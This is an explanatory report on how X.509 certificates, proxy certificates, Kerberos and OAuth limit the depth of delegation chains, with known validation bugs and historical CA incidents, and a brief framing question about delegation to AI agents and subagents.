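# Delegation depth limits in certificate chains, Kerberos and OAuth token exchange, and whether AI agents need them

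## What is a delegation chain, and what does it mean to limit its depth?

In computer security, delegation means that one party gives another the authority to act for it, while the second party stays identifiable as itself. The recipient often needs help from someone else and passes on part of that authority. A delegation chain is the ordered series of parties through which authority passes, from its source to whoever finally uses it. Three widely used technologies carry such chains: X.509 certificates (the signed documents behind secure websites), Kerberos (a login system common in company networks) and OAuth (the protocol behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar). A depth limit is a rule that makes authority invalid beyond a stated number of steps from its source.

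Suppose Alice authorises a travel service to book her a hotel in Lisbon for a week in June. The travel service has no contracts with hotels, so it calls a booking service. The booking service does not handle money, so it calls a payment service, which asks Alice's bank to release the funds. The bank has never dealt with the travel service or the booking service, but it has to decide whether the request traces back to Alice and stays within what she allowed.

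Without delegation, Alice could give the travel service her bank password. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), a paper on credentials for cloud services, describes how web users used to give out passwords so that LinkedIn could fill an address book or Mint could collect their financial data. With Alice's password, the travel service could do anything she can do with the account, and the bank could not tell which of them was using it.

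The bank could also keep a central list of every company that may act for every customer, but somebody would have to maintain it. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999), which explains the ideas behind a certificate format for granting permissions, gives a military example. If a firewall guarding a US Department of Defense network relied on a central list, it would have to store everyone who has access, along with further lists of who may edit each part of the first one. With delegation, it stores one entry, for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary grants access to subordinates, who grant it to theirs, and so on down to an enlisted man, who may use a single protocol but may not pass that permission on.

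### The parties and the distances between them

Each party in Alice's chain needs a credential to show to the next. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an authorization credential as a portable data object that ties an identifier to one or more access rights. Its everyday examples of credentials are a policeman's badge, a driving licence and a passport. The issuer signs or grants the credential, and the verifier checks it before allowing an action.

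These are roles, and one party can fill several. Alice issues a credential to the travel service, which becomes an issuer itself when it writes a narrower one for the booking service. The bank is the verifier, and its check has to end at something it already trusts, in this case its own record that Alice controls the account. Ellison and colleagues treat this kind of record as the source of power in a chain, since certificates only pass along what the record grants.

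A hop occurs when one party passes authority to the next, and delegation depth is the number of hops between the source and the current holder. The travel service is at depth one, the booking service at depth two and the payment service at depth three. The bank adds no hop because it checks Alice's authority but does not receive any.

Fan-out is the number of parties to whom one holder passes authority directly. In the story every holder has a fan-out of one, but the travel service might ask ten booking services for quotes, and each of those might use ten payment services. Then 111 companies (1 + 10 + 100) hold some of Alice's authority, and none is more than three hops from Alice.

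*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the specification for swapping one OAuth credential for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation in roughly the following way. Under delegation, the bank sees the payment service acting for Alice, while under impersonation the payment service uses Alice's identity and the bank sees only Alice. According to the specification, an impersonator's powers can still be limited in scope or time, and another part of the system may know about the impersonation, but the recipient need not. If every company in the chain impersonates Alice, the bank receives a credential with only her name on it and cannot tell one hop from ten, unless somebody has put a separate counter inside.

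### What a signature proves

The bank's confidence rests mostly on digital signatures. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, every signer has a private key and a matching public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses software to compute a signature, a string of bits, from the message and that key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the message, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

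Both assurances fail if the private key leaks, and neither establishes that a signed statement is true. Shirey distinguishes data integrity (nobody has changed the data) from the accuracy of the information that the data represent. If the booking service signs a statement that Alice agreed to pay €5,000, the signature proves that the booking service made the statement. The bank must still follow the chain back to determine whether Alice agreed and whether the booking service had any right to commit her money.

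A signed token is a credential consisting of a short message and its signature. The most common format on the web is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines standard fields, called claims, for the issuer, the subject (the party that the token is about), the intended recipients and the expiry time. All these fields are optional. A recipient must reject a token that names only other recipients or that has expired, give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree. The signature helps only if the verifier has good grounds to think that the signing key belongs to the named issuer. Otherwise, a thief could sign a well-formed token with his own key and write Alice's name on it.

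A valid signature also does not show that the party presenting a token is the party it was meant for. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. An issuer can prevent this by naming the recipient's public key in the token. The verifier then sends a fresh challenge, which the presenter must sign with the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless to anyone without that key.

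### Four things a designer can restrict

When Alice authorises the travel service, she can limit what it may do, for how long, who may use the authority, and how many times anyone may pass it on. Designers often set several of these limits at once, so it is easy to assume that one also enforces another.

A credential that contains only the restriction "up to €900, hotels only" has a narrow purpose, but it never expires and works for any holder. Somebody who finds a copy in an old log file two years later can book a hotel at Alice's expense.

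Now suppose the credential expires after ten minutes and has no other restriction. Anyone who holds it during those minutes can empty the account. A short lifetime limits the chain indirectly, since every further hop has to happen before the deadline, but software makes hops quickly. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues give an example token that lasts sixty seconds, which is enough time for one service to call another many times.

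Restricting who may use the authority does not necessarily limit how many times it can be passed on. If Alice names the travel service's key, nobody else can use that credential, but the travel service may still be free to write a new one for the booking service. Alice could also restrict every later holder by requiring each to be a licensed travel company. Birgisson and colleagues describe restrictions of this type, such as a link to a private photograph that works only for logged-in members of a certain group. Under Alice's rule, the authority could still pass through fifty licensed companies, with no limit on the sum or the duration.

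If Alice sets only a two-hop limit, the booking service can use the authority she delegated but cannot pass it to the payment service. The limit does not restrict how much the booking service can spend, how long it can use the authority, or how many booking services the travel service can appoint.

Attenuation means passing on no more authority than one holds. It applies to any of the four. The travel service attenuates when it turns "€900 on travel" into "€400 on a hotel" for the booking service. Macaroons, the credentials that Birgisson and colleagues designed, let a holder do this without contacting the issuer. The service that owns the resource uses a secret key to compute a code over the credential. To add a restriction, a holder uses that code as the key to compute a new code over the restriction's text, and passes on only the new code. The next holder can add restrictions in the same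 way but cannot remove earlier ones, because that would require the code the previous holder kept. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, a forum with access to blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service until 8 May gives one of its users a version that works only for block 235, until 1 May, from a single network address.

Ellison and colleagues put the burden on the verifier instead. They boil each certificate down to five fields: the issuer, the subject (here the recipient), whether the recipient may pass the authority on, what it permits, and the dates between which it is valid. The verifier then combines neighbouring certificates in pairs. A pair combines only if the recipient in the earlier certificate is the issuer of the later one, and only if the earlier certificate allows passing on. The result permits whatever both certificates permit, from the later of the two start dates to the earlier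 of the two end dates. Alice's chain might look like this:

| Issuer | Recipient | May pass it on? | Permits | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Travel service | Yes | Up to €900, travel | 1–30 June |
| Travel service | Booking service | Yes | Up to €400, hotel | 1–14 June |
| Booking service | Payment service | No | Up to €500, hotel | 10–20 June |
| *Combined: Alice* | *Payment service* | *No* | *Up to €400, hotel* | *10–14 June* |

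The booking service, by mistake or otherwise, wrote a certificate for more money and more time than it had. The combination cuts both back, so the payment service gains nothing from the excess. If the travel service had answered "no" in its certificate, the last two rows would not have combined, and the bank would have refused the payment service however small the sum.

### Three rules on passing authority on

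The yes or no in the table's third column is only one way to govern further hops. Ellison and colleagues report that their working group split into three camps: no control, which sets no rule about passing authority on; boolean control, which uses a yes-or-no permission; and integer control, which sets a numeric limit. Each camp had arguments, some of them about whether the other rules could work at all.

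Under no rule, any holder may pass on what it has, subject to whatever other restrictions apply.

With a yes-or-no permission, Alice can either stop the chain at the travel service or let the travel service and everyone after it decide whether to delegate further. She cannot let the chain reach the payment service and require it to stop there.

Alice can limit the chain's depth by writing 2 in the travel service's credential, which allows two more hops. The travel service may then write at most 1 in the booking service's credential, and the booking service may write only 0 in the payment service's, so the payment service cannot delegate further. A designer could also express this limit as a total of three hops from Alice, but has to specify which count applies, because a verifier that treats the 2 as the total would reject the payment service.

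Someone also has to enforce the limit. None of the seven standard claims that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura define for JWTs records how many hops remain. A designer can invent such a claim, but JWT software is supposed to ignore claims it does not understand unless the application requires otherwise. A bank whose software did not recognize the new claim would check the signature and expiry time on Alice's token, then pay at depth thirty just as it would at depth three.

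### From services to AI agents

Alice's chain has a fixed shape because engineers at three companies decided in advance which service calls which. The shape can vary if an AI agent replaces those services. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action towards a goal. When Alice asks for a week in Lisbon, the agent might start a subagent, another AI agent that does part of the task, to compare hotels, and that subagent might start one of its own to make the payment. It might instead start twelve, or the payment subagent might get stuck and start a helper. No engineer planned this chain, and its depth may differ each time Alice asks. *Token exchange with delegation in the agentic era*, a post for developers by the identity-software vendor Ping Identity, links the recent interest in delegation to AI tools whose actions are not predictable in advance.

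The same terms apply to AI agents. If every subagent has its own credential, the bank can in principle count hops as it did for the services. If they all share the first agent's credential, the bank sees a single hop however many agents took part, so a depth limit in the credential can't restrict their number. We can then ask whether such a pipeline needs an explicit hop limit or whether limits on purpose, time and holder are enough, and what harm a hop limit would actually prevent if someone set one.

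## How do X.509 certificates limit the chain beneath them?

When Alice's browser connects to her bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed document that ties the bank's name to a public key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of organisations whose signatures they accept, called certification authorities (CAs), but the CA that signed the bank's certificate is often not on the list. The server therefore sends further certificates, which form a chain between this CA and a listed one. The listed CA gives a second CA the authority to vouch for names, the second may give it to a third, and the last CA vouches for the bank.

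*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the rules for checking such chains. It is a specification of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF has published five updates to it but has not replaced it.

### Root, intermediate and end-entity certificates

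The top of the chain is a root certificate, which a CA writes about itself and signs with its own private key. Anyone can write such a certificate, so the signature alone proves little. The root certificate packages the CA's name and public key, and the browser trusts it because it arrived by a reliable route, such as with the browser itself. Cooper and colleagues call this starting point the trust anchor and leave it out of the path that the software checks.

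A CA uses an intermediate certificate to vouch for another CA. The end-entity certificate at the bottom of the chain belongs to a website, person or device that may not issue certificates. A browser that trusts a root and receives two intermediates and a website certificate checks three hops.

The 1993 rules for Privacy Enhanced Mail, an early scheme for secure email, fixed the shape of the chain in advance. Every path started at one authority under the Internet Society, which certified only policy authorities, and these certified the CAs of companies or regions. A CA could vouch only for names beneath its own, so a company's CA could certify only people and departments of that company. Cooper and colleagues explain that the certificate format of the time could not express finer limits, and that mail software had to know the individual policy authorities to judge a chain. Version 3 of the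 format, which standards bodies completed in 1996, added optional fields called extensions. These let CAs arrange themselves more freely and write their limits into individual certificates.

### The cA flag and the number beside it

The basicConstraints extension governs further hops and has two fields. The first, the cA flag, is true if the certificate's holder is a CA. If a version 3 certificate lacks the extension, or the flag is false, software must not use the certificate's key to verify signatures on other certificates. Without this rule, anybody with an ordinary website certificate could use its key to issue a valid certificate for Alice's bank.

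The second field, pathLenConstraint, is an optional whole number that limits how many intermediate certificates may follow in the path. The count excludes the last certificate in the path and any self-issued certificates, in which the same CA is both issuer and subject. A CA certificate without this field sets no limit.

X.509 therefore combines the yes-or-no permission with a numeric limit, while SPKI, Ellison and colleagues' format, kept the permission and rejected the number. The X.509 number is also easy to misread, because an intermediate with the value 0 can still sign website certificates. So 0 allows one more hop and 1 allows two. A limit of 2 allowed two more hops in Alice's travel chain but would allow three in a CA certificate, although the last recipient could not issue anything.

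An X.509 issuer can mark an extension as critical, and software that does not support the extension must then reject the certificate, whereas software may skip an unfamiliar claim in a JSON Web Token. CAs must mark basicConstraints as critical in every certificate whose key is used to verify signatures on other certificates.

A separate extension, name constraints, limits which names certificates lower in the path can cover, but not the depth of the path. For example, a CA can use it to restrict them to host.example.com and its subdomains.

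### How software checks the count

Cooper and colleagues describe checking the path one certificate at a time, starting from the trust anchor, though software may use another method that gives the same results. Their method keeps a counter that starts at the number of certificates in the path. A path always has more certificates than intermediates, so the counter cannot run out unless a certificate sets it lower.

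At every certificate except the last, the software does two things in this order:

1. If the certificate is not self-issued, it checks that the counter is above zero and subtracts one.
2. If the certificate has a pathLenConstraint smaller than the counter, it lowers the counter to that number.

GitHub's *Path Length Constraint*, a code repository, sets this procedure beside the version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

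Suppose a root signs Intermediate 1, which carries the value 1. Intermediate 1 signs Intermediate 2, which signs Intermediate 3, which signs a website's certificate. Intermediates 2 and 3 carry no value. The counter starts at 4 because there are four certificates below the root.

| Certificate | Counter on arrival | After subtracting one | Its own value | Counter on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
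| Intermediate 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate 2 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Intermediate 3 | 0 | check fails | | |
| Website | not reached | | | |

The browser rejects the whole path, even if every signature in it is genuine. If Intermediate 2 had signed the website's certificate itself, the path would have three certificates and the counter would start at 3. At Intermediate 1, the counter would drop to 2, and that certificate's limit would then lower it to 1. At Intermediate 2, it would drop to 0. The path would still pass, because the software does not run the two steps on the last certificate, which is the website's.

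The test files for Mbed TLS, an encryption library, contain both of these chains and list the same two expected results. BoringSSL, the encryption library in Chrome and Android, has a test in which a chain violates a limit of 0. The expected error in that test is also at an intermediate certificate, not the website's.

The second step can only lower the counter. A value of 50 in Intermediate 2's certificate would have no effect, so the limit holds even if the CAs below the one that set it are dishonest.

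### Why self-issued certificates do not count

CAs have to replace their keys from time to time. Suppose North CA, whose certificate carries the value 0, wants to retire its key. It generates a new key pair and uses the old private key to sign a certificate for the new public key. This certificate is self-issued because North CA is both its issuer and its subject. Browsers that have only the old key can now follow the path from it to the new key, and then to any website certificate that the new key signs.

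If the new certificate counted as an intermediate, the limit of 0 would make this path invalid, and North CA would have to ask the CA above it for a new certificate before it could change keys. Cooper and colleagues exempt self-issued certificates from the limit to allow for changes in a CA's keys or policies. The code comments in BoringSSL's *verify certificate chain* (2026) still quote the exemption.

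When one certificate hierarchy absorbs another, certificates issued before the merger can have the old self-signed root in the middle of their path. Mbed TLS's test files describe this case and treat such a path as valid.

In 2025 the security blogger blaufish, who had tested the constraint for a customer in 2018, described a loophole that the exemption creates. Suppose an attacker breaks into North CA. The private key may be in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but does not let him copy the key. He can still make his own key pair and have the device sign a certificate for it that names North CA as both issuer and subject. Because this certificate is self-issued, the counter stays at 0 and the check passes. He can then use his own computer to sign certificates for any website, even after North CA has locked him out, and browsers will accept them until somebody discovers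 and revokes the self-issued certificate.

He could have used the device to sign the fake website certificates directly, and a limit of 0 would not have prevented that either. But he would have had to stay inside North CA's systems and request a signature for each one, risking discovery each time. With the exemption, he needs only one signature from the device and can keep issuing certificates after he loses access to it.

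Because self-issued certificates do not count toward the limit, pathLenConstraint limits how many times authority passes to a CA with a new name. When the limit is zero, authority can pass through fifty keys that all belong to "North CA", but not to a CA with a different name. In a chain of honest CAs, this is nearly the same as limiting hops. Name constraints have the same gap, since the software does not apply them to a self-issued certificate unless it is the last in the path. They still apply to the website certificate at the end, so a CA confined to host.example.com could not use this gap to vouch for Alice's bank.

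Blaufish suggests comparing the CA's records of issued certificates with the security module's log of signatures, because a signature with no matching certificate may indicate misuse. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, would also expose the attacker if browsers refused certificates missing from the logs. Online revocation checks help less, because an attacker can give a certificate the serial number of a legitimate one and may have written into it the address that software uses to check its status. Blaufish would have preferred a setting that disables self-issued certificates.

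### Where the software got it wrong

Blaufish's customer wanted to know whether pathLenConstraint would stop an attacker with a stolen CA key from creating further CAs. Blaufish built a chain with a root whose pathLenConstraint was 1, an intermediate whose pathLenConstraint was 0, a CA called EvilServer beneath the intermediate, and an end-entity certificate also called EvilServer. OpenSSL accepted the chain, even though the intermediate's limit of 0 forbids the EvilServer CA.

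OpenSSL counts up from the bottom of the path and compares the count at each CA with the limit in that CA's certificate. It used to include the end-entity certificate in the count and add one to every limit to compensate. The end-entity certificate in this chain had the same name as its issuer, so OpenSSL treated it as self-issued and did not count it, but still added one to the limit. A limit of 0 therefore worked as a limit of 1. In one of the corrections, Dukhovni, an OpenSSL developer, used Cooper and colleagues' definitions to argue that only a CA certificate can be self-issued.

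The same code had a second fault. A 2018 thread on the openssl-users mailing list, *Path Length Constraint ignored for Root and any self-issued certificate*, reported that OpenSSL did not check the path length limit in self-issued certificates. Such a certificate does not count towards the limits set by other certificates, but its own limit should still apply. Dukhovni removed the condition that caused this in another correction.

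BoringSSL began as a fork of OpenSSL and had the same fault until 2026. The fix, in BoringSSL's *crypto/x509*, includes a chain that the old code wrongly accepted. From the top, the chain has a root with a limit of 2, an intermediate with a limit of 1, a self-issued certificate for that intermediate's new key with a limit of 0, another intermediate, and a final certificate. The chain satisfies the first two limits, which allow two and one further intermediates, and breaks only the 0 that the CA set when it moved to its new key. If a CA had tightened its limit when it changed keys, Chrome's library would still have applied the old one. The damage was limited because the restrictions higher up still worked.

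Cooper and colleagues forbid a pathLenConstraint in a certificate whose cA flag is not true, where it would mean nothing. m-j-jam (2020), in *crypto/x509*, reported that the certificate library of Go, Google's programming language, let programmers create such certificates anyway, and that the latest version of OpenSSL had begun to reject them. Certificates that had worked stopped working once the software checking them became stricter, but the fault gave nobody extra authority. The developers scheduled a fix for Go 1.15. Their first attempt also rejected the value −1, which according to Go's documentation means that no limit is set, so they had to correct it in May 2020.

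Another feature of the library seems more dangerous to me than the one in that report. In Go, a path length of 0 means "not set" unless the programmer also sets a second field, MaxPathLenZero, to true. A programmer who writes 0 to set the strictest limit but forgets the second field will create a CA certificate with no path length limit.

Other software has been too strict. In *BasicConstraints pathLenConstraint validation*, oigor asked why wolfSSL, another encryption library, rejected a real website's certificate chain. The Baltimore CyberTrust Root and the Verizon intermediate beneath it both had the value 3, and wolfSSL required every CA certificate's value to be smaller than its issuer's. The first person to reply agreed that equal values should pass. Under Cooper and colleagues' procedure, a larger value should pass too, because it leaves the counter unchanged.

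Micro Focus describes a certificate chain with path length limits of 5 and 2, followed by a CA with no limit of its own. Novell's engineers changed how their certificate server validated such chains after a discussion on the IETF's mailing list, because no rule requires a CA to set a limit in the certificates of the CAs beneath it. The limit of 2 still applies to the CA without one, so the chain can include one more intermediate below it.

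After his tests, blaufish asked "who actually verifies path length constraints?" He suspected that hardly anyone did, because he had easily found faults in code that had probably been wrong for years. He was one tester working on one library, but BoringSSL's fix eight years later supports his suspicion. Most software seems to handle the ordinary case correctly, where an issuing CA with a path length limit of 0 has another CA beneath it. The faults involve self-issued certificates and unusual numbers, which is where an attacker would look first.

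### Would a limit of 0 have stopped the known cases?

A limit of 0 does more against a CA that makes a mistake than against an attacker who controls a CA's key, as in blaufish's scenario. In 2011 TURKTRUST, a Turkish CA, gave two customers certificates with the cA flag set to true instead of ordinary website certificates. One customer later used its certificate to sign a certificate for Google's domains without Google's permission. Google noticed in December 2012, and browser makers blocked the certificates in January 2013.

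A path length limit of 0 in TURKTRUST's issuing certificate would have prevented this in any browser that applied the check. The customer's certificate was in the customer's own name, so it was not self-issued and would have counted toward the limit. The counter would already have been at 0 when the browser reached that certificate, so the browser would have rejected the Google certificate below it. The limit would have worked despite the mistake in the customer's certificate because it would have been in TURKTRUST's issuing certificate, which did not contain the mistake.

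In 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues set out to show that CAs should stop using MD5, a function that reduces a document to a short digest. A CA's signature covers only the digest, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same digest. The researchers prepared a harmless website certificate and a CA certificate with identical MD5 digests, had a commercial CA sign the website certificate, and copied the signature onto the CA certificate. Browsers accepted this CA certificate, although the commercial CA had never seen it.

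The forged certificate had its own name, so in principle a path length limit of 0 in the issuer's certificate would have blocked it. But the researchers' issuer was a root, and software may ignore the constraints in a root certificate, according to the passage of Cooper and colleagues' specification that blaufish quotes. Mbed TLS's tests expect the library to enforce a limit in a root, but OpenSSL did not do so at the time. Blaufish therefore advises CAs to put the limit in the first intermediate certificate.

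The researchers also chose the contents of the forged certificate, including its name. If the issuer had had a path length limit of 0, they could have used the issuer's own name, which would have made the certificate self-issued and exempt from the limit. A limit of 0 might therefore have blocked the certificate they made, but I doubt it would have prevented the attack. Retiring MD5 fixed the underlying problem.

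### What public CAs do

The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public web certificates, has long let each CA choose its own path length limit. Under its Baseline Requirements, CAs must include basicConstraints in intermediate certificates and may add a pathLenConstraint. The requirements advise against setting one in root certificates.

CAs commonly set a limit of 0 on issuing CAs, which sign end-entity certificates and normally have no need to create further CAs. Blaufish describes a typical hierarchy as a root, a policy CA with a limit of 1, and an issuing CA with a limit of 0. A more complex organisation might give its policy CA a limit of 3. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, has set a limit of 0 on the intermediates that sign them.

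Public CAs can set such tight limits because they know years in advance how their hierarchies will be structured. A user who hands a task to a program lacks that knowledge, since the program may need help from machines the user has never heard of.

### Proxy certificates: lending authority to a program

In 1997 the Globus Project released a security library for computing grids, which joined computers at several institutions so that researchers could run large jobs across them. The library let a user's programs act for the user with certificates derived from the user's own. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) made this practice an IETF standard in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*. They call the library the dominant security solution in grids worldwide, though some of them had helped to design it.

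In one example, an engineer named Steve wants to move many large files between machines on his company's grid. He submits the requests from his laptop to a transfer service, which may not start until after hours, when he is offline. The service then contacts the source and destination machines for each file, which connect directly to each other. Every machine has to prove that it is working for Steve, but his private key is on a smartcard, and he wants to enter his PIN only once.

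Steve's smartcard signs a proxy certificate for a program on his laptop. The program signs one for the transfer service, which signs one for each storage machine. At each step, the recipient generates its own key pair and sends only the public key to be certified. If somebody steals the transfer service's private key, Steve does not have to replace his own.

Steve has an end-entity certificate, which ordinarily may not sign other certificates. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Proxy Certificate Profile*, an early draft of the standard, Tuecke, Engert and colleagues (2002) expected readers to object that letting Steve sign a proxy certificate turned him into a CA. They answered that Steve, unlike a CA, does not give names to people. A proxy certificate must not have the cA flag set to true, and it can sign only other proxy certificates. A thief with Steve's proxy can therefore misuse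 Steve's authority but cannot create a certificate for Alice.

### How the proxy count works

Each proxy certificate must contain a critical extension called ProxyCertInfo, which holds a policy and an optional number, pCPathLenConstraint. The number sets the maximum depth of the proxies beneath the certificate. If it is 0, the holder may not sign any proxies, and if it is absent, that certificate sets no limit. The user's own certificate never limits proxies, so a company's CA cannot restrict how many levels of proxies extend from it. The user has to set the limit in the first proxy they sign.

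The verifier first checks Steve's certificate in the ordinary way, then starts a new counter at the number of proxy certificates in the path. At each proxy, it lowers the counter to the proxy's own limit if that limit is smaller. Before moving to the next proxy, it checks that the counter is above zero and subtracts one.

In Steve's transfer, the path to a storage machine has three proxies, so the counter starts at 3. Suppose he wrote 1 in the laptop program's proxy instead of the 2 he needed. The verifier lowers the counter to 1 at that proxy, then subtracts one before moving to the transfer service's proxy, which leaves 0. The check before the storage machine's proxy then fails, so the two storage machines cannot prove to each other that they are working for Steve.

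An ordinary CA certificate with the value 1 would have allowed two more certificates beneath it in the chain, where the proxy allows one. The difference comes from the order of the steps. The CA procedure subtracts one before it applies the certificate's own limit, and it subtracts nothing for the last certificate in the path. The proxy procedure applies the limit first and then subtracts one for every certificate that follows. A limit of 0 therefore forbids any further certificates beneath a proxy but still allows a last certificate beneath a CA.

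The proxy count also has no exemption for self-issued certificates, and a proxy certificate can't be self-issued. Its name must be the issuer's name plus one more component, so the two names always differ. The storage machine's name, for example, is Steve's name plus three components. When a proxy expires, Steve can sign a new one from his smartcard, so he doesn't need a certificate linking an old key to a new one.

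### What a proxy inherits

The policy in ProxyCertInfo determines what the holder may do. Every verifier must support two standard policies. Under the inherit-all policy, the proxy receives all its issuer's rights, and Tuecke and colleagues say it effectively impersonates the issuer for authorisation purposes. Under the independent policy, it inherits nothing and has only the rights granted to it by name.

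The independent policy makes sense when a new process needs its own identity more than it needs Steve's permissions. The early draft gave proxies no identity of their own, so every process appeared under Steve's name. The final standard gave each one a distinct name, so Steve can tell one storage machine exactly which name to expect from the other. The validation procedure counts independent proxies like any others, even though Steve passes them no authority.

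Inherit-all falls between delegation and impersonation as this report uses the terms. The verifier receives the whole chain and can see that a proxy is present. But many grid services looked up permissions by the name in the user's certificate, and a service that checks only that name treats every process in the chain as the user. Tuecke and colleagues considered it an advantage that services using name lookup could accept proxies with little change.

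An issuer can also write a restricted policy. The standard does not define a language for such policies, and a verifier that does not understand the one in use must refuse the proxy's inherited rights. Suppose Steve may read and write files A and B, and he issues a proxy with a policy that allows only A and C. The proxy can use A, but not B, which the policy leaves out, or C, which Steve had no right to give. If another trusted authority grants the proxy the right to read file D, it can read D as well. Attenuation therefore applies only to the rights the proxy inherits from Steve.

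### What the limit did for grid users

Tuecke and colleagues give one use for pCPathLenConstraint. Some grid services that start jobs accepted a request only if the requester could delegate a proxy to them, because the new job would need one. If an attacker steals a proxy with the value 0 from Steve's running job, he cannot sign a valid proxy for another such service, so he cannot use the stolen proxy to start jobs there.

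A thief who steals a proxy certificate and its private key can still use them directly for whatever the proxy's policy permits until the certificate expires. He can also copy the key to other machines without affecting the depth count, because copying adds no certificate to the path. The standard defines no method for revoking proxies, though it suggests that users could adapt existing ones. It usually recommends a short lifetime and a narrow policy to limit the damage from theft.

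The verifier can also set its own limit, since it can determine the delegation depth from the path. Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a highly secure machine might refuse all proxies or accept only one level of delegation. This protects the machine when users don't specify a limit, which may well happen because the default is no limit.

Like any depth limit, the number does not restrict fan-out. The 2002 draft partly addressed this by letting users put proxies into groups, so that the processes moving one file could not interact with those working on another. According to the draft, listing detailed restrictions for every process would be cumbersome, and perhaps impossible in advance.

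The path also does not establish which machines held the authority. The additions to Steve's name need only be unique, so a serial number will do. The 2002 draft had an extension for tracing the delegation, but the authors left it out of the final standard because they could not agree on what it should contain. Some wanted only the identities of the two parties at each hop, while others wanted full details of the proxy and a signed statement that the recipient had accepted it. Without such a record, a verifier that learns of a break-in at one transfer service can count the hops in a path but may be unable to tell whether the path went through that service.

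Tuecke and colleagues took many of their ideas from Kerberos, in which users also carry short-lived credentials that they can forward to other machines. The main difference is that in Kerberos a central service, the Key Distribution Center, must issue each forwarded credential, while a proxy's holder can sign the next one without contacting anybody. A central issuer could refuse to create a forbidden credential, but an attacker with a stolen proxy can sign any number of forbidden proxies, and only the verifier's check makes them useless.

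## How does Kerberos limit services that act for a user?

A Kerberos server usually has to ask the Key Distribution Center (KDC) for a credential, called a ticket, in a user's name, so the KDC can refuse to extend a delegation chain when the server makes that request. Before issuing the ticket, the KDC checks the user, the ticket the server already holds and the pair of services involved, but it doesn't count hops.

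Kerberos began at Project Athena at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies the current version. The KDC stores a secret key for each user and server, and a user's key can come from their password.

When Alice logs in, her computer asks the KDC for a ticket-granting ticket (TGT). The KDC encrypts the reply with Alice's key, so nobody else can use it. Her computer then presents the TGT whenever she needs a ticket for a server, so she does not have to type her password again.

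Suppose Alice opens her employer's expenses website. The KDC creates a service ticket containing her name, a new session key and an expiry time, and encrypts it with the website's key. It also sends the session key to Alice's computer. Her computer then gives the website the ticket and a timestamp encrypted with the session key. The website decrypts the ticket with its own key and uses the session key inside to decrypt the timestamp. A thief who copied only the ticket could not have produced the encrypted timestamp.

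The website now has to fetch Alice's claims from a database that gives each employee different permissions. The database cannot open her ticket, because the KDC encrypted it for the website. The website could log in to the database under its own name, but the database would then have to let it read everybody's claims and rely on it to show Alice only hers. An attacker who took over the website could read them all. If the website instead had a database ticket in Alice's name, the database could apply her permissions itself.

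A Kerberos ticket identifies the client, and the server decides what that client may do. A ticket in Alice's name works on one server for a limited time, but whoever uses it there can normally do everything Alice can. Kerberos on its own has no way to limit a ticket to, for example, hotel bookings of up to €400.

### Proxiable and forwardable tickets

In Neuman and colleagues' design, the user's own software decides whether to pass authority on, and two yes-or-no flags control what it can pass.

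Kerberos tickets often work only from the network addresses they list, which makes stolen tickets harder to use. The proxiable flag lets the KDC issue a proxy ticket, which is a new service ticket that works from a different address. In Neuman and colleagues' example, a user who wants to print a document gives the print server a proxy ticket for the file server that holds it. The print server can then fetch the document as the user, but cannot use the ticket at the mail server.

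The forwardable flag does the same for TGTs. Neuman and colleagues describe forwarding as giving a service "complete use of the client's identity". Forwarding suits a user who logs in to a remote machine and wants to work as if sitting in front of it. The flag is off unless the user's software requests it. Even with the flag off, a user can get a new TGT on the remote machine by typing a password there.

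The KDC marks a forwarded TGT with another flag and sets the same flag in every ticket it later issues based on that TGT. Servers may treat tickets with this flag differently. But the flag is a single bit, so it cannot record who forwarded the credentials or how many times.

A service could also copy a TGT and its session key to another machine without involving the KDC. If the ticket lists no network addresses, which Kerberos permits, the copy works there too. The forwardable flag has no effect on this, much as copying a proxy certificate and its key does not increase the proxy count.

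### Where a forwarded TGT can go

Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview*, part of a specification called MS-SFU, sets out how a web server uses a forwarded TGT. Applied to Alice, the steps are:

1. Alice's computer gets a forwardable TGT at login and uses it to request a second, forwarded TGT.
2. It sends the expenses website her service ticket, the forwarded TGT and the session key for that TGT.
3. The website presents the forwarded TGT to the KDC and asks for a database ticket in Alice's name.
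4. The KDC issues the ticket, which names Alice as the client and does not mention the website.
5. The website uses it, and the database responds as it would to Alice.

This is impersonation rather than delegation, since the request identifies only Alice to the database. In step 3, the KDC will also issue the website a ticket to any other server, such as the one holding Alice's mailbox or the personnel files. An attacker who takes over the website can do this with every TGT that users have forwarded there, for as long as each TGT lasts.

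The KDC can set a flag called OK-AS-DELEGATE in its reply to Alice's computer, meaning that the server is a suitable recipient of her credentials under the policy of the realm (the organisation's own Kerberos domain). Neuman and colleagues allow the client to ignore the flag. The flag applies only to the server that receives the credentials and doesn't limit which services that server contacts next.

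Windows administrators call this arrangement unconstrained delegation. According to Microsoft's *Updates to TGT delegation across incoming trusts in Windows Server*, a July 2019 update turned it off between separately administered Windows networks that trust each other, though administrators can turn it back on. After the update, authentication requests failed for some applications that depended on it.

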